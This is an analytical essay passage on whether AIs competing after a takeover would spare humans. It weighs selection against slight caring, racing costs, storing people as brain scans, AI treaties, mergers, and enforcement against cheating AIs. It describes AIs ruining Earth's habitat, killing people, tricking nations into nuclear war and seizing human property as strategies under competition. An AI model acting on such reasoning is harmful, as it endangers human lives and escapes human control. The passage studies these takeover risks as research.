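### Would competition wear away slight caring?

These calculations also help with a disagreement about whether AIs would keep caring about humans. In a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Eli Tyre argued that "minute slivers of caring" are particularly likely to disappear under competition. He expected AIs to build new AIs that differ in how much they care about humans and how cautiously they create successors, and selection could act on those differences. He wrote that a tiny amount of caring could save humanity only if the early AIs had some of it and AIs learned to coordinate before many generations had passed.

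Christiano had taken the opposite view in an earlier comment, reprinted in the same discussion. He called selection against small amounts of kindness roughly trivial. If so, whether an AI had any kindness would depend mostly on how its mind had formed.

Christiano is right if caring means always using a fixed billionth of one's resources, because by the standing-cost formula given earlier, such a small handicap takes far too many doublings to matter. Tyre would be right if the fraction were 1%, but that is more than most people would mean by a sliver.

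Another participant objected that kindness is a continuing expense and takes up the largest fraction of an AI's resources at the beginning, when humanity is largest relative to the AI. This is a reasonable worry, but the damage is limited if people's needs stay the same while the AI grows. Suppose an AI with resources Y has to spend a fixed amount h on people and reinvests the rest. It grows at a rate proportional to Y − h, while its rival grows at a rate proportional to its own resources. If both start with Y₀, the caring AI's size relative to its rival approaches

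1 − h/Y₀

If looking after people takes 1% of the AI's resources at the start, the AI ends up 1% smaller than its rival and falls no further behind. With yearly doubling, this continuing care sets the AI back as much as a one-off delay of about five days. The AI would keep falling further behind if humans multiplied as fast as it did, or if it kept giving them a fixed percentage of its growing wealth.

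A one-off delay doesn't gradually remove caring AIs either, since their share of the total falls once and then stays where it is.

Tyre's claim holds only if the handicap recurs in each generation or contest. In the launch-race example, with a typical gap of a year, an AI that lost a month before every contest would be about half as likely as an equally capable rival to win ten in a row. Over 50 contests, it would be only about 3% as likely. Caring would then disappear even though it used very little of the AI's lifetime resources, because it slowed the AI at the moments that decided who survived. Christiano accepted a similar point about training. He thought an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability.

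Greenblatt replied to Tyre that selection should ultimately favour AIs that care about long-run power, and that an AI could do whatever power required and still care a little about humans. But he agreed that extreme competition could vastly increase the resources needed to save people. If racing AIs boiled the oceans, saving people might require huge shelters, and an AI that put only a millionth or a billionth of its concern into human survival might not devote enough resources to build them. He was fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before that happened.

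Tyre answered that an AI can keep up with its rivals in two ways. It can have values that happen to suit the competition, or it can be patient enough to do what competition requires whatever its values are. He tentatively expected the earliest AIs to be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as people. Selection would then act mostly on values at first and on patience later, so more slight caring would survive if patient AIs appeared after only a few generations. This seems plausible, but it still requires the early handicap to be much larger than a billionth, because a few generations of selection against a handicap that small would change almost nothing.

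### Whether human survival can wait

Shulman's patient agents keep up with their rivals by postponing what they value, but the people alive now won't survive until the race ends unless the AI protects or preserves them. It could shelter them, freeze them, or scan their brains. Alternatively, it could let them die and create new humans later.

Shelters would change people's lives the least. They would have to be ready before industry made the surface uninhabitable, so the AI would have to build them when a delay would hurt it most. It would then have to defend them against rivals.

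Freezing people or scanning their brains would greatly reduce the resources the AI needed to look after them, but it would save little time, which matters far more to the AI in a race. Scanning would, however, let the AI keep copies of people in many hidden places, so a rival could no longer destroy everyone, or threaten to, by attacking a single habitat.

The wait could be much shorter than billions of years. Suppose that when the AI stores people, reviving and housing them all would take all its resources. After its resources had doubled 30 times, the same job would take about a billionth of them. That would take 30 years if they doubled every year, or 14 months if they doubled every two weeks. A patient AI with very slight concern for humans could then revive them during the race, if it had survived and still cared.

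Those conditions are demanding. If one of two equal rivals cares about humans and only the winner survives, people who depend on that AI to revive them from scans have at best an even chance of waking up. An indifferent winner might keep the scans if someone found a use for them, but it would have no reason of its own to run them.

It is also unclear how many people storage would save. Nobody knows how to revive a frozen person, though a far more capable AI might learn. Greenblatt counts a scan that never runs as death, even if the person would have accepted being scanned. But he expects that an AI with any motive to run stored people would do so, because it would take so few resources. Soares says most people he meets doubt that a running copy of their brain would be them. For someone with that view, an AI that scans everyone and destroys their bodies has killed them, however well it treats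 the copies.

Letting everyone die and making new humans later would be the easiest option for the AI, but it would save nobody alive today.

### AIs that care and still sacrifice humans

AIs could therefore kill humans even if selection had never shaped the AIs' values. Suppose two equal AIs would each give up 1% of their resources to save humanity, which is ten million times the billionth discussed above. Their resources double yearly, and each can save a month by ruining the human habitat. If its rival waits, an AI that goes ahead increases its share of the total by 2.9%, which is more than the 1% it would give up to save humanity. If its rival goes ahead, the habitat is lost anyway, so waiting achieves nothing. Both therefore go ahead and humanity dies, though each AI ends up with half of the total, just as it would have if both had waited.

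This can happen within a single generation, without either AI changing its values. Unlike indifferent AIs, these two might still revive anyone they had managed to store.

Greenblatt argues that because Earth is a shared habitat, fast industrial expansion will happen if even some of the powerful AIs want it, unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them. An AI that holds back alone may therefore fall behind without saving anyone. It can still build shelters for humans by itself, so shelters are a more realistic aim than a habitable planet when some rivals don't care whether humans survive.

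An AI could sacrifice humans because it cares about humanity, if it wants as many flourishing human lives as possible and doesn't mind whether they are lived now or later. If it and its rival would otherwise each get half of the 10²² reachable stars, a 2.9% loss is more than 100 billion billion stars. Those could support vastly more people than the eight billion on Earth, so this AI would have a stronger reason to race than one that only wanted to avoid killing people who already exist. Concern for particular people, or a refusal to kill them, would protect humans better in a race than a general love of humanity.

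### More rivals

If an AI waits a month while its rivals don't, its loss at yearly doubling rises from 2.9% with one equal rival to about 5.6% with a great many. Greenblatt also points out that the more rogue AIs there are, the likelier it is that at least one would benefit from mass death, for example from a pandemic. If each AI independently had a 5% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit would be about 40% with ten AIs and 92% with 50. If the AIs were copies of one system in similar circumstances, their chances would not be independent, so the real increase could be much smaller.

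A commenter on Greenblatt's notes didn't see why the number of AIs should matter so much. The commenter thought that killing most people would help almost any misaligned AI that wasn't yet powerful enough to ignore humanity, so the strength of the leading AI is what matters. Greenblatt replied that some AIs would gain nothing from mass death, but that having many AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would. He also noted that a failed takeover attempt could kill many people, so preventing such attempts would save lives even if another AI took over later.

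Fear of rivals could also make an AI hurry. Another commenter argued that a risky plan looks better to an AI that expects a rival to strike at any moment, and suggested that the quickest plan might be to trick countries into a nuclear war. The AI would need enough working robots and factories after the war to rebuild. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of all people, which is well short of extinction.

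Rivalry could protect some people for a while, because competing AIs might want human help. Forethought expects AI systems at first to direct human workers in existing factories around the world, since most of the workers and machines an AI would need are spread across many countries. An AI that depended on these workers would lose output if they died, which would give its rivals a reason to kill them. Once robots could do the work, no AI would need the workers.

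## What could stop the race, and whether that would protect humans

One remedy for harmful competition is to change what it rewards. For example, Bostrom suggests taxing uploads that outsource their mental functions and subsidising those that keep living full human lives. He prefers this to preventing dangerous types from arising, which might require a static society with no experiments or enhancement.

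A single country that protected minds that enjoy art and friendship would fall behind its rivals. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one gives up a tenth of its growth to protect these minds. By the time its rival has doubled its resources ten times, the protective country has doubled its own only nine times and is half its rival's size. Its policy stops selection from favouring joyless minds at home, but competition between the countries still favours the rival. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control evolution in the long run.

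In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies existed within reach. A singleton could also be a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code whose followers favour each other so much that everyone else has a reason to join. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form.

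### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi thinks any of three conditions could halt competition: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong defence advantage. A defence advantage needs no common authority, so if he is right that it could halt competition, a singleton isn't the only solution.

A world government would have a monopoly on force, so it could ban practices that would otherwise win. It might form by agreement or by conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi thinks a similar acceleration could take some country from 15% to perhaps 95%. The government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape most of the future.

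Separate powers can sometimes limit competition among themselves without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for the spots. Each fisher moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves.

States find this harder, even when they are rational, because they hide their strength from each other and can't easily commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and that country accepts 60% of the disputed territory instead of fighting. It could then use that territory to grow stronger and demand the rest. One solution Assadi mentions is for each side to deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks the treaty.

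Assadi gives the people of the Andaman Islands as a possible example of a strong defence advantage. They kept hunting and gathering while farmers took over the continents, because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none of these conditions holds, Assadi calculates, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence advantage, given neither of the others)

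With invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the product is 12%. Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger, not to argue for particular numbers. If the three probabilities were equal, each would have to be under about 22% for the product to fall below 1%.

The result is a minimum because a world government could exist and still let the race continue. The second and third probabilities have to be conditional because one problem can prevent several solutions. If countries fail to form a world government because they can't verify each other's promises, they will probably fail to make strong treaties for the same reason.

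Assadi also adjusts for the chance that humanity dies out or uncontrolled AIs seize power first. If that chance is 25% (another invented number), the 12% falls to 9%. But asking whether AIs would spare humans assumes that they have already taken over, so one has to estimate all three probabilities again for a world that AIs control.

### Before the colonists are out of reach

Coordination also has to start early enough. Hanson thinks the crucial era starts when competitive colonisation of the stars first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth and innovation slow, catching them becomes much harder, and colonists who are far enough ahead can do as they like.

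Suppose rule-breakers leave at 90% of the speed of light, and the home system sends a force after them ten years later at 99%. The force catches them 110 years after they left, 99 light-years from home. If technology has stopped improving and both sides travel at the same speed, the force never catches them.

Bostrom answers that a singleton could postpone distant colonisation until it knew how to control its colonists. It could give them all a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, and it could improve its safety checks until the chance of defection approached zero. But if the number of launches doubles every generation, the chance of defection per launch has to more than halve every generation, or defectors will almost certainly appear eventually.

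To protect humans on Earth, an agreement would have to come much earlier. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, roughly a 9,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If AIs doubled that power use every year without moving their industry into space, their waste heat would match the incoming sunlight after about 13 years, and the planet would become uninhabitable before that. A treaty about the galaxy made a century after AIs took over might therefore come too late to protect anyone on Earth.

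### One AI far ahead

The race would end if one AI became strong enough to stop all the others. *The Polarity Problem* starts from the idea that this will happen if the first power-seeking AI gains power quickly compared with the delay before the second, but considers this too vague as it stands. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company's two strongest competitors are a month behind. By the earlier delay calculation, a month's lead is small if resources double every year but large if they double every two weeks.

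An AI could pull ahead faster still by improving its own software. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), Guive Assadi gives a 5–10% chance of an explosion in which each improvement speeds up the next. He reasons that recent progress has also relied on more chips and data, and that an explosion would happen too fast for anyone to add much of either. He therefore expects many AIs to gain power gradually.

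A dominant AI would lose almost nothing by sparing humans, but nobody could force it to, so human survival would depend entirely on what the AI valued. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that outcomes with several powers are probably safer for humanity.

Whether several AIs would be safer for humans than one depends partly on what a single AI can do alone. Suppose each AI independently has a 50% chance of caring slightly about humans. With five AIs, there is a 97% chance that at least one cares, but only a 3% chance that all of them do. Five are therefore safer than one if a single caring AI can protect people from the others, but much more dangerous if a single indifferent AI can ruin the planet. The number of AIs matters less if developers trained them all in similar ways.

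### Agreements and mergers among AIs

Several AIs might instead agree to stop racing. They could perhaps bind themselves more firmly than states can, by inspecting each other's code or jointly building a machine to enforce the treaty. Assadi doubts that either method would be perfect. Neural networks may be as opaque to AIs as brains are to people, and one party could sabotage the shared machine. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to hide a flaw in software for verifying nuclear disarmament. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon.

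AIs might also merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of this but makes it harder to get everyone in the larger company to serve its interests. Dai thinks merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because they could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

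Humans could benefit from a merger without taking part in it. Suppose one of two equal AIs would give up a billionth of its resources to save humanity, and the other would give up nothing. If their successor gives equal weight to both sets of goals, it would give up about half a billionth. The successor has no rivals, so delaying a month to save humanity would lose it only about one part in 60 billion. That is less than it would give up, so it would wait. It would refuse only if the caring AI's goals had less than about a 60th of the weight.

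The caring AI could get the same result without merging by giving its rival resources in exchange for waiting too. Its own delay and this transfer would together use about one part in 30 billion of its resources, far less than the billionth it was willing to give up. A binding agreement therefore seems quite promising for humans if even one powerful party cares about them, as long as the AIs make it before the habitat is gone.

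*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding promises could also enable extortion and brinkmanship. An AI might bind itself to wreck Earth unless its rival handed over territory. It could gain little by threatening a rival that would give up only a billionth of its resources for humanity, but much more by threatening one that cared a great deal about humans.

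### If none of the AIs cares

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional race between AI companies leads to a treaty enforced by a superintelligence called Consensus-1. A commenter describes Consensus-1 as limiting one rival AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, with the rest distributed through markets and other arrangements that include humans. In reality, AIs that didn't care about humans would need some other reason to leave them any resources, let alone a quarter of those in space.

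Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models what humans could bargain for. An indifferent AI will accept an agreement that leaves humans as well off as they were before AI only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ

- x is the share of resources that humans need for this.
- θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without human help.
- γ is the damage humans could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's full output.

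If an AI needs humans for 5% of its output and humans could destroy another 2%, they can bargain for a share of up to 7%. Once the AI no longer needs them, they can bargain for only up to 2%, and Mohseni expects the fraction they could destroy to shrink as AIs become more capable.

Humans need much less to survive than to be as well off as before. If their needs stay fixed while the AI grows, the share of resources they need also shrinks. Their survival then depends on whether they could destroy more than they need to live on, however rich the AI is. This is a little more hopeful than Mohseni's result, but after a takeover humans could probably do very little damage.

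He therefore recommends securing commitments while humans can still halt the development of more independent AI. After that, he adds, any laws protecting humans would depend on an enforcer. If the enforcer is another AI, its values matter as much as those of the AI it restrains.

Hanson had hoped that ordinary law would protect humans, just as retirees with no useful skills are safe in a country whose inhabitants respect their property. Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, replied that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves, let alone the same laws that protect humans. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AIs could respect each other's property and still take everything from humans, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking his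 hens' eggs.

Assadi argues the opposite in his essay on property rights. If AIs seized what humans own, each AI would have to fear that its own property would be taken next. He notes that the other American states could easily take Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion, and thinks they don't mainly because that would destroy trust in property everywhere. For the same reason, a less capable owner, such as a man selling ice cream on a beach, can be safe from a more capable one, such as Amazon.

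Assadi accepts that this protection would fail if one AI dominated or if AIs could coordinate almost perfectly. So the better AIs are at ending the race among themselves, the less they need a legal system that might also protect humans. The argument is also much weaker after a takeover, because any AIs that still trust each other have learned that they can seize control from humans safely. It is mainly a reason to think that AIs with their own property might not take over.

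### Catching the cheats

If AIs did agree to protect humans, they would have to punish those that cheated. Mohseni models this as a contest between AIs that leave humans a share of their resources and AIs that leave them nothing. The AIs that leave nothing spread only if their expected penalty is smaller than the share the others give up. The expected penalty is the chance of being detected times the fraction of resources an AI then loses.

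Sparing humans takes so few resources that very weak enforcement could be enough once the AIs are secure. If it takes a billionth of an AI's resources, a 1% chance of losing 1% of them is 100,000 times the penalty required. Enforcement has to be much stronger during the early race. If resources double every year and sparing humans means a month's delay, an AI that skips the delay gets about 6% ahead, so the expected penalty must also be about 6%.

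In Mohseni's model, if AIs police each other, detection gets worse as more of them stop caring about the rule. An expected penalty that starts at twice the level needed to deter cheating becomes too small once more than half the AIs are cheating, and cheating then takes over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

### Safe behind their borders

If defence were much easier than attack, each AI could stop competing without having to trust the others. An AI that cared about humans could then protect those in its own territory for as long as it liked. But an indifferent AI could also ignore outside pressure, so AIs elsewhere that cared about humans couldn't help the people in its territory.

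Defence also protects only what an AI already holds. AIs that can't conquer each other may still race for unclaimed stars, and wreck Earth to get there sooner. Assadi suggests that groups with uncompetitive values might compete hard until they were safe, as Shulman's patient agents do. This strategy wouldn't help people living through the race.

The expansion of the universe will eventually separate groups of galaxies so completely that they can't affect each other, but only in tens of billions of years, which is far too late to protect humans. Deterrence could work much sooner. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could bombard Seoul. A small AI that cared about humans might similarly deter attacks on a shelter, but it would have trouble protecting the climate,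 because every AI on Earth would share the same atmosphere.

### The dangers of suppressing competition

Permanently stopping a race might take an alarming amount of control. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating agents with locust-like values, and limits on reproduction, technology, weapons and settlement in space. Such agents would reject any agreement, so someone would have to keep them from arising or becoming powerful. He compares this to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

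The authority might fail, because it would have to foresee new threats and prevent selection among its own departments and successors without stopping all learning and growth. Carlsmith also warns that people who call for more control tend to imagine their favourite version and may get a totalitarian or stagnant one instead. He still concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from locusts.

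Bostrom, who made the case for a singleton, sees similar dangers. When one country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can emigrate or copy a more successful neighbour, or that neighbour can overtake or invade the country. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so none of this could happen. Trying to create a singleton by force could also start a war.

Assadi calls the permanent loss of potential through competition *value erosion*, a term from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. He suspects the problem is not very tractable, meaning that even the best realistic effort would not lower its probability much. If competition shapes history more than deliberate decisions do, a deliberate decision to stop it may have little effect. The effort could also do harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign for world government lowers the chance of value erosion from 12% to 8%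 but raises the chance of permanent global tyranny by five percentage points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the campaign does more harm than good. Assadi thinks that promoting coordination among many powers may be safer.

The same risk would exist in a world run by AIs. If an AI singleton or a perfectly enforced treaty froze the values of the AIs in charge, it would preserve any concern they already had for humans. But if they had none, it would prevent any later AI that cared about humans from gaining enough power to help them.
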